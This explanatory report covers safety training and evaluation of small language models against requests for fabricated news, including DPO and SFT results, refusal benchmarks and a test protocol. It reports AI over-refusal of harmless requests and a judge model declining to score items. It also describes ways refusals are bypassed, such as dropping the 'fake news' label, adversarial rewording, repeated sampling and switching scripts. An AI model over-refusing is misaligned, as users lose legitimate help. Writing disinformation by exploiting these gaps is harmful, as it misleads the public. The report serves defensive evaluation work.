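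The team tried DPO three times, twice on the previous version of the model and once on the new one. The first attempt used answer pairs from an existing dataset, none written by the model, and didn't help. The second paired refusals with harmful answers the model had produced. A cautious first round of 24 steps barely moved the margin. A second round of 153 steps raised it to 1.03, and the model now favoured the refusal more than it had at the start in almost every training pair. The team then had the model respond to 16 new harmful requests, and it refused none. It also seems to have refused none of four requests from its own training data, though the paper's wording is ambiguous. The third attempt used about 28,400 pairs published by other researchers, and again the model's safety didn't change.

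A DPO margin has no maximum, although Menezes and colleagues call a margin of 1.0 "perfect". In an invented example, a refusal starts with a log-probability of −40 and a short fake headline with one of −5. DPO raises the refusal's log-probability by 10, to −30, and leaves the headline's unchanged, so at a β of 0.1 the margin is 0.1 × (10 − 0) = 1.0. The refusal is now about 22,000 times as likely as before, which the training software records as a success. But the headline is still e²⁵, or about 72 billion, times as likely as the refusal, which a user would see about once in ten trillion requests.

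To make the two answers equally likely, DPO would have to raise the margin to 3.5. By then, its push on the parameters would be only about a seventeenth as strong as at the start. Training could still reach that margin with enough steps or a higher learning rate (the size of each step), but the loss would be very low long before the user saw any change.

The real figures appear to follow the same pattern. Menezes and colleagues report a "reward" of +0.85 for the preferred answers. If they used the standard definition, this is β times the average rise in log-probability, so the log-probability of the refusals rose by about 8.5, making them roughly 5,000 times as likely. The same calculation suggests that the probability of the harmful answers fell only by a factor of about six. If refusals were rare enough to begin with, neither change would show up in 16 attempts.

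The example is simplified because it follows one exact refusal, and a model can refuse in many ways. The total probability of all refusals depends heavily on the first token, where the model starts either an apology or an article. Menezes and colleagues give this as the general lesson of their failures. During DPO, the software scores two complete, existing answers, but in use the model must generate its own first token.

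They suggest that DPO failed because the model had a strong tendency to comply and the dataset was small. Dataset size doesn't explain the third attempt very well, since 28,400 pairs is a lot for a model of this size. But they publish few details about that attempt, so it's hard to tell what went wrong.

### When DPO makes refusals rarer

Manacá's refusals apparently became more likely, but not by enough. DPO can also make the preferred answer less likely. If a refusal's log-probability falls from −30 to −32 while the rejected article's falls from −5 to −20, the margin at a β of 0.1 is 1.3, which is higher than in the earlier example. The probability that both answers lost has to go to other answers, which may be refusals or different fake articles.

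Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and found that it could happen even when they trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose sharply. The model represents words as lists of numbers, and the lists for "No" and "Never" are similar, so lowering the probability of "Never" also lowers that of "No". Training then moves the model in the direction of the difference between the two lists, which can happen to raise the probability of a word with the opposite meaning.

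The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach models to refuse unsafe prompts more often. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

The best remedy they found was to remove pairs whose two answers were too similar in the model's internal representation, which worked better than the common fix of adding an SFT term to the loss. *DPO-Shift* (2025) instead changes how much the rejected answer counts in the margin, which helps keep the preferred answer probable. Meta also got good results when training Llama 3 with pairs of answers that were nearly unrelated in the model's representation. For fabricated news, this suggests pairing a refusal with a finished article rather than with a half-refusal that shares most of its words.

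DPO can still be useful once a model refuses reliably. Zbib and colleagues applied it after SFT, using 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless pairs. In one version, the harmless pairs ranked a helpful answer above a refusal. Qwen2.5-3B then refused fewer harmless prompts, down from 22.6% to 17.9%, but also fewer harmful ones, down from 92.8% to 86.1%. Llama 3 8B refused more of both, up from 22.0% to 31.3% on harmless prompts and from 92.8% to 96.2% on harmful ones. In another version, one Llama run refused 74.8% of harmless prompts. Developers can't predict DPO's effect from the training figures alone, so they have to let the model write its own answers and count the refusals.

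### How SFT taught Manacá to refuse

After the failed attempts, Menezes and colleagues went back to SFT, following the approach of the Japanese AnswerCarefully project. They trained the model on refusals, on helpful answers to requests that an overcautious model might refuse, and on general instructions. To save computation, they used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

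The SFT loss probably explains much of the difference. A refusal with a log-probability of −40 has an SFT loss of 40, so SFT, unlike DPO, can't reach a low loss while the refusal remains very unlikely. But the team also changed the data and other settings between the DPO and SFT runs, so the comparison isn't controlled.

The team needed several rounds to get the mix of training data right. They increased the number of harmful requests from 50 to 465 and generated 1,539 refusal examples from them, but kept only 200 general instructions, so the share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%. In a small test, the resulting model refused all 16 harmful requests but also 17 of the 34 harmless ones. Raising the general data to 1,700 examples cut the refusals of harmless requests to 8. Some of the remaining mistakes were serious, such as refusing to advise someone who wanted to help a friend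 in crisis. The team then increased the helpful examples from 145 to 280, partly by repeating good answers about crises. The final version, v4, refused 15 of the 16 harmful requests and 4 of the 34 harmless ones.

Menezes and colleagues then varied the share of general data more systematically. They trained six models, each on the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful examples plus enough general data to make up 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% or 60% of the total. The models with up to 30% general data refused all 16 harmful requests, and those with 40%, 50% and 60% refused 15, 14 and 15. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 11 of 34 at 10% general data to 3 at 40% and 2 at 50%, then rose to 4 at 60%. The team places a "knee" at 40% to 50%, where the model refuses few harmless requests and still refuses nearly all harmful ones.

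The general direction is believable, because refusals of harmless requests dropped sharply, from 11 to 2 or 3, and the earlier rounds followed the same pattern. The exact location of the knee is much less certain, because the rise at 60% amounts to two requests and the team trained only one model at each point. The team also calls the result exploratory. Adding general data enlarged the dataset from about 2,000 examples to about 4,500, so the models with more general data also trained for more steps. The scan therefore can't fully separate the effect of the proportions from that of longer training.

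A developer shouldn't copy the ratio of refusals to other examples either. Refusals made up about 44% of the mix for Manacá v4, compared with 5% in most of the mixes that Zbib and colleagues chose for their Arabic study. Their models already refused roughly 70% to 86% of harmful prompts before this training, while Manacá refused almost none. A model that has never learned to refuse plausibly needs a larger share of refusals than one that only needs to refuse more often.

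For the final test, the team used 218 harmful requests and 184 harmless ones, and compared v4 with four other Portuguese models.

| Model | Parameters | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manacá v4 | 1.72 billion | 97.2% | 9.2% |
| Tucano2-qwen | 1.5 billion | 70.6% | 9.2% |
| Tucano-1b1 | 1.1 billion | 15.1% | 14.1% |
| Tucano-2b4 | 2.4 billion | 14.7% | 21.2% |
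| TeenyTinyLlama | 0.46 billion | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Manacá v4 refused 212 of the 218 harmful requests (95% confidence interval 94.1% to 98.7%). Tucano-2b4 refused a larger share of the harmless requests than of the harmful ones, so a model of this size can learn to refuse without learning which requests to refuse. Safety training lowered v4's score on a test of following precise formatting instructions from 27.8% to 22.2%.

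The team read the six answers that its automatic check hadn't counted as refusals. Four were refusals in unexpected wording and one was clearly harmful, but the paper doesn't explain the sixth. It also doesn't describe a similar reading of the other 212, so an answer that opened with a refusal and then complied could have been counted as safe. The team found no overlap between the test requests and the training data, but it seems to have checked only the ordinary instructions, not the 1,539 refusals. If some test requests closely resembled those, the 97.2% refusal rate would overstate how reliably the model refuses new requests.

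We don't know whether v4 would refuse to write a fake news report. Menezes and colleagues don't list the categories of harmful requests they used for training or testing, and their paper never mentions disinformation. They have published the models' raw answers, but until someone checks them, the 97.2% only shows that a model with under 2 billion parameters can learn to refuse a wide enough set of requests to pass a test of this kind. That makes it less likely that small models write fabricated news simply because they're too small to learn refusals.

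### What changes with size

Size seems to affect how well a model can tell harmful requests from similar harmless ones. While training Llama 3, Meta varied the mix of safety data and ordinary data and found that its 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger share of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter models to become about as safe. The smaller models also had a worse balance between complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Meta therefore used different mixes for different sizes. It measured this on internal tests that outsiders cannot repeat. Also, 8 billion parameters is at the top of the small range.

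The Arabic study allows a comparison at smaller model sizes, because Zbib and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same kinds of mixes.

| Refusals in the training mix | 3 billion: harmful refused | 3 billion: harmless refused | 7 billion: harmful refused | 7 billion: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.1% | 9.5% | 69.9% | 8.3% |
| 5% | 92.0% | 22.6% | 92.0% | 18.8% |
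| 20% | 95.8% | 32.4% | 95.8% | 27.8% |
| 30% | 96.3% | 35.3% | 96.0% | 30.6% |

The two models refused nearly the same share of harmful prompts after each mix, but the smaller one refused about four to five percentage points more of the harmless ones. Zbib and colleagues also trained both models with the data files in four different orders at each of three ratios, and the smaller model refused more harmless prompts in eleven of the twelve comparisons. This fits Meta's finding fairly well, though two models from one family can't establish a general rule. Llama 3 8B is larger than either and refused 26.1% of harmless prompts after training on the 5% mix, so a model's earlier training can matter more than its size.

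The 5% mix made Qwen2.5-3B refuse about 260 more harmful prompts and about 1,400 more harmless ones. AraSafe contains nearly nine times as many harmless prompts as harmful ones, and the imbalance is probably greater in ordinary use. A developer who adds thousands of refusals about fake news to a small model should expect a similar rise in refusals of harmless requests, most likely those for satire, fiction and ordinary news writing. These figures depend on an automatic judge that agreed with human reviewers on 88.7% of a sample of 300 answers, but its mistakes are unlikely to account for such a large increase.

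Training a model to refuse more often on one kind of text also doesn't guarantee that it will refuse more on another. Zbib and colleagues trained their models on Modern Standard Arabic, then tested the chosen models on Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters and numerals. Qwen2.5-3B refused 92.8% of the harmful prompts in AraSafe, which is mostly in Modern Standard Arabic, but only 34.8% of a separate set in Arabizi. It had refused 22.9% of the Arabizi set before training, so the training carried over a little. The Arabizi prompts were synthetic and the judge was less accurate on them, but the difference is far too large for that to explain. If a small model loses most of its refusals when the script changes, a developer can't assume that training it to refuse requests about weapons or hate speech will make it refuse a politely worded request for a disinformation headline.

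*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters and found no consistent relationship between size and safety. In most families, the larger models were more vulnerable to attack. This doesn't really contradict Meta's result. Meta controlled the training mix and measured how much safety data each size needed, while Li and colleagues attacked finished models whose developers may have put very different amounts of work into safety. A larger model may learn more easily which requests to refuse and still be easier to manipulate into answering them, perhaps because it follows complicated instructions better.

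### Distillation after safety training

Distillation can undo some of a model's safety training. Li and colleagues found that models generally became less safe after learning to reason step by step by imitating the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, though not every model in the comparison got worse. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, so the finding may not hold for models with only a few billion.

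Distillation of this kind is SFT on another model's answers, which suggests a simple explanation. If those answers mostly solve maths and programming problems, training rewards thorough, helpful answers and includes almost no examples of refusing. The parameters that produced the old refusals can then drift without increasing the loss. Li and colleagues similarly point to the amount and proportion of data for each task, and argue that developers should treat safety as an explicit goal at this stage too.

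Mistral AI distilled Ministral 3 before its instruction training, when the model had few learned refusals to lose. The risk of losing refusals is greater when someone distils new skills into a finished model that already refuses. They would need either to include refusals and harmless requests that resemble the refused ones in the new data, or to repeat the safety training afterwards. In both cases, they would need to test the model again before releasing it.

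## Measuring compliance with requests for fabricated news

A tester checks whether a model will write fabricated news by asking it for some, counting how often it complies, and judging how reliable the count is. Small choices in this process can change the result by tens of percentage points, so two careful tests of the same model can produce very different results.

### Choosing the requests

Headlines are quick to generate and easy to check in bulk. The ones McCutcheon and Brogly collected averaged 12.8 words. An article also needs invented detail, such as a quoted official or a casualty figure, and its length gives the model room to add a warning or contradict the claim. A model might treat the two kinds of request differently, so a release test should include both and report them separately.

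The length limit also needs to be high enough for models to finish their articles, because a cut-off article may have lost a disclaimer in its last line. When Menezes and colleagues tested their Portuguese model Manacá and its rivals with a limit of 512 tokens, up to 32% of answers were cut off, and the team had to generate every answer again with a limit of 1,024.

Whether writing a fabricated story counts as a safety failure also depends on its subject. McCutcheon and Brogly's prompts didn't specify a subject, so the models chose their own, and many of the headlines were about aliens or miracle cures. A sensible refusal policy would allow many of these, so a model that writes them hasn't clearly failed. In *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2023) instead used 20 false stories that professional fact-checkers had documented, including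 the claim that the Bucha massacre was staged. They gave ten models the claims either alone or with a paragraph of background. The models supported the claims more and disputed them less when given the background.

Well-known falsehoods can make a model look safer than it is. The models in that study were more likely to dispute the claim that vaccines cause autism than most other claims, and they tended to go along with regional stories. Kaneko and colleagues' benchmark, JailNewsBench, alters real news from 2020 and 2021, and they warn that a model trained on accounts of those events may spot the fabrications more easily. Testers should therefore add new false claims about real organisations, because the model can't have seen those claims debunked.

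Compliance rates can depend on how openly a request states its purpose. Vykopal and colleagues asked for an article supporting a claim without saying that the claim was false. Kaneko and colleagues' standard request openly asks for invented details, and a second version adds an instruction that calls the task fake news. Adding that instruction cut Qwen3-4B's compliance rate from 69.2% to 19.4%. A tester who used only the second version would conclude that the model usually refuses, although a user can leave out the added instruction.

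McCutcheon and Brogly's prompts also contained the word "fake", and their models hardly ever refused. The two studies used different models, lengths, subjects and system messages, so comparing them can't show which of these made the difference. Finding out would require changing one at a time.

### Setting up the model

The system message can determine the test result. McCutcheon and Brogly described the headlines as fictional in theirs and told the models to output only the headline, which discouraged warnings. The main test should use no system message, or the one the developer ships with the model. A second run with a system message that a news-writing application might use would show how much the result depends on the message.

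The layout of the prompt also matters, especially for small models. Menezes and colleagues tested an intermediate version of Manacá with chat layouts that it hadn't seen in training. The average probability of the tokens it generated fell from 0.656 to 0.347, and its answers drifted off topic. When they asked it about photosynthesis in one of these layouts, it described a photo. They tried only a handful of questions, but the failure was obvious. A program that checks for refusals would find none in these answers and count them as compliance.

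Each language should be tested separately, because refusals learned in one language may not carry over to another. If a tester detects refusals by matching phrases, the list should cover both English and the language of the prompt, since the model may refuse in either. Native speakers should check the requests, as they did for the test portion of JailNewsBench.

Sampling settings can change whether a model refuses the same prompt. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including Gemma 4 E2B and E4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on general harmful and harmless prompts. They first used greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest token, and noted which prompts each model refused. At a temperature of 2.0, an average of 91.9% of the sampled answers to those prompts were still coherent refusals. But with ten samples per prompt, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused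 prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal.

A release test should report compliance both for a single attempt and across ten attempts, because someone running a downloaded model can repeat a request ten times. The main result should come from the developers' recommended settings, however, and a temperature of 2.0 is far above what most of them recommend. Howard and colleagues also stopped every answer at 128 tokens, which is too short to catch a model that apologises and then writes the article anyway.

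### Recognising a refusal

Phrase matching takes the least work of any method. A program searches each answer for wording such as "I cannot" and counts everything else as compliance. It misses refusals that use unexpected wording, which is why Manacá's apparent failure rate fell from 2.8% to 0.46% after Menezes and colleagues read the flagged answers.

A program that detects refusals by searching for set phrases can mistake a fabricated article for a refusal. If a minister in the article says "I cannot comment on the arrests", the program may match "I cannot" and mark the response as safe. Searching only the opening sentence avoids most of these mistakes, but the program then misses refusals that come later, and it still counts an apology followed by a complete article as a refusal.

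Human readers handle these cases better. Vykopal and colleagues had two people sort each answer from seven of their models into refusals, articles with a disclaimer, and everything else. The readers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. GPT-4 did the same job and reached only 0.45 against the human labels. For Falcon, a model with 40 billion parameters, the difference was large:

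| Falcon's 120 answers | Human readers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 35 | 17 |
| Article with a disclaimer | 11 | 52 |
| Neither | 74 | 51 |

GPT-4 counted half as many refusals as the human readers did and nearly five times as many disclaimers. It put 69 answers in these two protective categories, compared with the readers' 46, so a tester relying on it would have thought Falcon safer than it was. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may well classify answers more accurately, but a tester has to check that against human labels.

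Even if every answer is labeled correctly, the measured compliance rate depends on how the categories are defined. Vykopal and colleagues count an article with a disclaimer as safe, but a user can delete the disclaimer and post the rest. Such answers are better counted as compliance and reported separately, because the disclaimer still warns an honest user.

Harmless substitutes are also hard to classify. A model asked for a false story about a bank run might write about an invented bank, or report the claim and debunk it. In both cases the model hasn't refused, but it hasn't supplied the false story, and phrase matching counts the response as compliance.

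Testers should count incoherent text separately from compliance and refusal. Kaneko and colleagues' judges marked 8.8% of Qwen3-4B's answers to the standard request as ungrammatical or meaningless, compared with 4.4% for GPT-5. Counting such text as compliance makes small models look more dangerous than they are, while counting it as refusal makes them look better trained than they are.

### When the judge fails

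LLM judges are the only practical way to label many thousands of answers, but the final score can hide their failures. Menezes and colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's model, to score answers in MT-Bench-PT, a Portuguese set of open-ended questions with six items on safety. Claude declined to score answers to two of the six, whichever model had written them. The service returned each refusal as a successful response rather than an error, so the software averaged the remaining four scores. The team searched its records and found the same problem in eight earlier reports.

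The scores were correct, but they covered fewer questions than readers would have assumed. This problem could be larger with fabricated news, because a judge may be most likely to decline to score the most sensitive requests, and dropping those would bias the result. Menezes and colleagues now print the number of scored items beside each average and count the judge's refusals.

A tester can also calculate how much the missing verdicts could change the compliance rate. Suppose a judge scores 90 of 100 answers and finds that 9 comply, so the software reports 10%. The true rate is 9% if none of the ten missing answers complied and 19% if all of them did.

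The wording of the judge's instructions can also change the measured rate of harmful answers. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, which Menezes and colleagues cite, Zhang (2026) gave one judge model twelve versions of the same instructions. The judge assessed six large models' answers to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a public safety benchmark. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge classified as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, although the answers and the definition of harm stayed the same. Zhang had no human labels to show which version was most accurate.

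The 24.2-point difference covers all kinds of harm. For the 65 misinformation requests, the difference across all six models was only 5.4 points, but the average rate for those requests was just 7.3%, so the choice of wording still mattered a good deal.

The low average may come from the definition of harm. Zhang told the judge to call an answer harmful if it gave specific, actionable information that enabled the harmful behaviour. Like AILuminate's test for dangerous information, this definition fits bomb-making better than false news. A judge applying it could reasonably mark a fabricated report of a bank failure as not harmful. A better test for fabricated news is whether the answer contains a false news text that someone could post unedited.

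Wording the judge's question without negatives also helps. Kaneko and colleagues asked their judges whether an output "refrain[s] from refusing to answer", so "yes" means that the model complied. Yet they report excluding outputs that got a "yes", which would remove the articles they went on to score. This is presumably a mistake in the description, but the same wording could confuse a judge model.

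### How much a sample can establish

A test that finds no refusals doesn't prove that the model never refuses. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. If a fraction p of n independent trials are refusals, the interval runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z × √[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √[p(1 − p)/n], gives a range from 0 to 0 when p is 0, which is absurd after a short test. With no refusals, the Wilson interval starts at 0 and its upper end reduces to

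z² / (n + z²) ≈ 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

After 16 trials without a refusal, as in Manacá's failed DPO run, the upper bound on the refusal rate is 3.84/19.84, or about 19%. The model could refuse nearly one request in five and still produce that result. After 2,000 trials without a refusal, the bound falls to 3.84/2,003.84, or about 0.19%. A tester needs 381 trials without a refusal to bring it under 1%. The same formulas work for compliance, so Manacá's single clear failure in 218 gives an interval of about 0.1% to 2.6%.

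McCutcheon and Brogly drew 2,000 headlines from each model, using six prompts about 333 times each, and several models never refused. For those models, the 0.19% upper bound on the refusal rate applies only to the six prompts, under that system message and those settings. It is weak evidence about how they would respond to a seventh prompt. In the extreme case where the wording alone decides whether a model refuses, the test amounts to six trials, and the upper bound is 3.84/9.84, or 39%.

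Most cases lie between these extremes. Statisticians handle them with an effective sample size,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of samples per prompt and ρ measures how alike the answers to one prompt are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different prompts) to 1 (always the same outcome). The table gives the approximate upper bound on the refusal rate after 2,000 answers without a refusal.

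| Design | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 prompts, about 333 samples each | 0.19% | 6.2% | 39% |
| 200 prompts, 10 samples each | 0.19% | 0.36% | 1.9% |

Nobody knows ρ for these models, and a test with no refusals can't estimate it. It is unlikely to be zero, given how much a single added instruction changed Qwen3-4B's answers. The results of Howard and colleagues also suggest that it is above zero. In the model that lost the most refusals, 84% of sampled answers were still coherent refusals. If every prompt were equally likely to lose its refusal, about 83% of prompts would have lost it at least once in ten samples. Yet no model gave a coherent non-refusal to more than 38% of its prompts. Incoherent answers, which count as lost refusals, explain some of the gap, but the rest suggests that the losses cluster on certain prompts.

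Another problem in McCutcheon and Brogly's study is that many of Gemma 3's headlines were repeats, and 2,000 near-copies contain less information than 2,000 distinct headlines. The calculation also treats the prompts as a random sample of everything users might ask. No list written by one research team can be such a sample, so even the second row of the table is optimistic.

### Why other scores can't replace this test

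A model can earn a high general safety score and still write fake news on request. GPT-5 identified only 6 of the 939 prompts in Do-Not-Answer as related to fake news, so a model could comply with all six, refuse everything else and score 99.4%. HarmBench has a much larger share, with 65 misinformation requests out of 400, but a model that complied with every one could still refuse 84% of the set. A developer can use such a benchmark to measure compliance with these requests only by reporting the relevant category separately, and then the sample is small.

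A related benchmark, released in 2026 by the Institute of the Estonian Language, tests whether models repeat Russian state narratives. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that the institute tested 60 models without web search, using 75 questions in three languages about 14 narratives. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each answer from 1, for repeating Russian talking points, to 5, and disinformation experts at Propastop, an Estonian organisation, checked the scores.

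Most of the benchmark measures whether a model repeats falsehoods when asked about a contested subject, not whether it fabricates news on request. A model can answer correctly that Russia's annexation of Crimea was illegal and still write a fake report about a bank. The benchmark also covers only one country's narratives, so it doesn't test whether a model will write a story with a false polling date for a local election.

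The Estonian study's questions come in neutral, biased and malicious wordings. The malicious ones directly push the model to generate disinformation, according to 24 Канал's *Эстонское исследование показало, какие ИИ лучше всего противостоят российской пропаганде*, so results on them would be relevant to a release test, at least for this kind of subject. ERR News' *Estonian study finds AI models still vulnerable to propaganda prompts* reports that loaded questions made some models up to twice as likely to give propaganda-like answers, and that cheaper and open models did notably worse in Russian.

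However, the headline score combines the ratings for all three wordings. According to *KI-Propaganda-Benchmark*, a German article about the test, the Institute of the Estonian Language takes the geometric mean of the ratings and scales it to 0–100. This penalises weak answers more than an ordinary average would. For example, ratings of 5, 5 and 1 have an ordinary mean of 3.67 but a geometric mean of 2.92. A tester can't recover the malicious-prompt result from the final score. The source data is a better place to look, and the institute's public leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, links to it.

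Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) describes how researchers at a NATO centre in Riga asked four AI applications about Latvia's elections and examined the sources cited in the answers. They found that 34.6% of the Russian answers cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 4% of the Latvian answers. A small model running offline retrieves no sources, so this measure can't show whether it would fabricate a story.

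### A minimal test protocol

One developer with a desktop PC can run the following test. It uses 200 harmful and 200 legitimate requests in each language the developer claims to support well.

1. **Fix the setup.** Use the exact weights planned for release, the prompt layout from training, the recommended sampling settings and no system message unless the model ships with one. Write down the highest acceptable rates of compliance and over-refusal before seeing any results.

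2. **Write 200 different harmful requests.** Ask for headlines in half of them and full articles in the other half. Name real people or organisations, and vary the subject across politics, money, health and local affairs. Most requests should simply ask for the story. The rest can ask for invented details or use the words "fake news", and the results for each wording should stay separate. None of the requests should appear in the training data.

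3. **Match each one with a legitimate request.** Write new near-matches of the kind used in training, with the same subject, length and form, and change only what makes the request acceptable under the policy.

4. **Generate one answer to each request, then nine more.** The first answers give the main rates. All ten show how often a persistent user would get at least one usable article. Allow at least 1,024 tokens for articles. At the speeds McCutcheon and Brogly measured for models of up to 8 billion parameters, 2,000 articles of 400 words would take roughly four hours.

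5. **Sort the answers into six groups.** These are refusals, harmless substitutes, usable fabricated news, fabricated news with a disclaimer, incoherent text, and answers for which the judge gave no verdict. For legitimate requests, the main thing to record is whether the model gave the help the user asked for.

6. **Check the judge.** Two people should independently label at least 200 randomly chosen answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and read every answer it declined to score. Run the judge with three differently worded instructions and report the range. If it disagrees with the readers much more than they disagree with each other, revise the instructions and check them on new answers.

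7. **Report counts and intervals.** Calculate the Wilson interval from the 200 first answers, not from all 2,000. If 150 of them comply, the rate is 75% and the interval is about 69% to 80%. If the model refuses 18 of the 200 legitimate requests, over-refusal is 9%, with an interval of about 6% to 14%.

8. **Count the pairs.** A pair is correct only if the model withholds the fabricated story and helps with the legitimate request. A model that refuses everything gets no pairs right, and neither does one that refuses nothing. Publish the outcome for each pair too, because equal totals can hide different behaviour. Manacá and Tucano2-qwen each refused 17 of the same 184 harmless requests, and not one request was on both lists.

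## What small models did when asked for fabricated news

Small models usually write fabricated news when someone asks for it. The fourteen models that McCutcheon and Brogly tested in September 2025 refused fewer than one request in a thousand. In the benchmark that Kaneko and colleagues published in March 2026, the three small models refused about a third of the requests, and about four in five when the request openly called the task fake news. Large commercial models refused more often but still complied about half the time. The two studies' results differ sharply on whether small models react to the words "fake news".

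### Headlines from fourteen models

McCutcheon and Brogly asked each model for 2,000 headlines. Half of the requests were for over-the-top or low-quality headlines, and half were for headlines that could pass for real news.

| Model | Refusals of over-the-top requests (of 1,000) | Refusals of believable requests (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10 | 0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 0 |
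| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 1 |
| SmolLM 1.7B | 0 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Phi-3 14B, Phi-4-mini (3.8B), Phi-4 14B, Granite 3.3 2B and 8B | 0 each | 0 each |

Altogether, the models refused 19 of 28,000 requests, or 0.07%. The paper's abstract gives a count of 24,000 headlines, which probably excludes the two Gemma models that McCutcheon and Brogly dropped from part of the analysis because their output was so repetitive. The abstract also gives the minimum model size as 1.7 billion parameters, although Llama 3.2 1B is smaller.

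The 14 models refused 15 over-the-top requests and only 4 believable ones, but most of that difference comes from Llama 3.2 3B, which refused 10 over-the-top requests and no believable ones. The other 13 models refused 5 over-the-top requests and 4 believable ones, which shows no real pattern. A developer would want models to refuse more of the believable requests, since believable headlines can do more harm.

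Some of these models refuse other kinds of requests. When Microsoft tested Phi-3-mini on XSTest, the model refused 150 of the 200 unsafe prompts, but in this test it refused one request in 2,000. Microsoft may have tested a different release, but such a wide gap suggests that the model had learned to refuse and that the headline requests didn't trigger that behavior.

Some of the compliance was arguably correct, given the "fictional" system message and the many absurd headlines. Nobody is likely to act on Phi-4's headline about aliens living under the surface of Mars. But farmers or traders might believe Phi-3-mini's headline about the World Health Organization urging immediate action over a superbug in New Zealand cattle, which names a real organisation. McCutcheon and Brogly grouped the headlines by type of prompt and ran automatic quality classifiers on them, but didn't count how many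 a policy should have blocked, so we don't know how many of the 27,981 headlines were failures.

The refusal count is also rough, because phrase matching misses unusually worded refusals. The software kept only the most plausible sentence of each answer, which would have removed any warning after the headline. Even if the count had missed nine out of every ten refusals, the true rate would be only 0.7%. Having only six prompts is a more serious limit.

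### Altered news reports in 22 languages

For a more demanding test, Kaneko and colleagues randomly drew 10,000 news items for each of 34 regions from a public collection. For each item, GPT-5 chose the best fit from four motives: making or losing money, influencing politics, changing a group's social standing, or stirring readers' emotions. It then wrote a request in the local language for a false article serving that motive. One request quotes a report about Leinster, an Irish rugby team and the defending champions, and asks for an article portraying the team as divided and close to collapse.

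The test set included about 30,000 of these requests, so chance has little effect on the overall percentages. But the percentages give a false story about a rugby team the same weight as one about an election, and don't measure how often a model did something seriously harmful.

The table gives compliance rates for three versions of the requests. "Fabrication described" is the standard version, like the Leinster request, which asks for invented details without calling the result fake news. "Fake news named" adds an opening instruction that calls the result fake news. "Adversarial rewording" gives the average compliance rate across several kinds of rewording.

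| Model | Fabrication described | Fake news named | Adversarial rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 69.2% | 19.4% | 86.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% | 20.3% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek-8B | 67.5% | 15.2% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 62.9% | 16.9% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60.6% | 18.6% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 64.1% | 13.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 51.2% | 10.2% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 49.8% | 12.5% | 77.6% |
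| Claude 4 | 47.3% | 11.8% | 76.1% |

Labeling the requested article "fake news" cut the three small models' compliance by 45 to 52 percentage points, so these models can refuse to write a false article. They mostly comply when the request describes the same fabrication without the label, as one would expect if the description alone didn't trigger a refusal. Since a user can leave the label out, the compliance rates without it, 66% to 69%, are the better guide to ordinary misuse.

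Even those requests include an instruction to invent details. The benchmark has no requests for the story without that instruction, and small models may well comply with such requests more often.

Kaneko and colleagues tested how well refusals hold by adversarially rewording the requests that describe the fabrication, but not the ones that name fake news. The fair baseline is therefore the original wording of the descriptive requests. Against that baseline, Qwen3-4B's refusal rate fell from 30.8% to 13.7%, a relative drop of 56%, and Claude 4's fell from 52.7% to 23.9%, a relative drop of 55%. Across all nine models, the relative drop was between 44% and 57%. On these figures, rewording reduced the small models' refusals by about the same proportion as Claude's, but the small models refused less often to begin with.

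The two DeepSeek models are versions of Llama that DeepSeek trained on answers from its much larger R1 model. This kind of distillation made most models less safe in the comparison by Li and colleagues, but the effect hardly appears here. DeepSeek-8B complied about as often as Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B when the request described the fabrication, and less often when the request called it fake news.

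The judging leaves some doubt about the exact figures. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 decided whether each answer was a refusal, so three of the nine tested models helped judge their own answers. One judge's vote was enough to exclude an answer, which would make compliance look lower than it was if the rule worked as intended. Kaneko and colleagues compared the judges with human readers on how harmful the articles were, but report no such comparison for refusals.

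To compare fake news with other harms, the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the requests to ask for toxic or socially biased content. They conclude that models refused the rewritten requests more often, but the direction isn't entirely certain because their explanation of the minus signs in the results contradicts this conclusion. Compliance differed by about 2 to 5 percentage points. Qwen3-4B's differences were among the smallest, at 1.9 points for toxic content and 3.1 for social bias. In either direction, the differences are small compared with the effect of adding the words "fake news" to a request.

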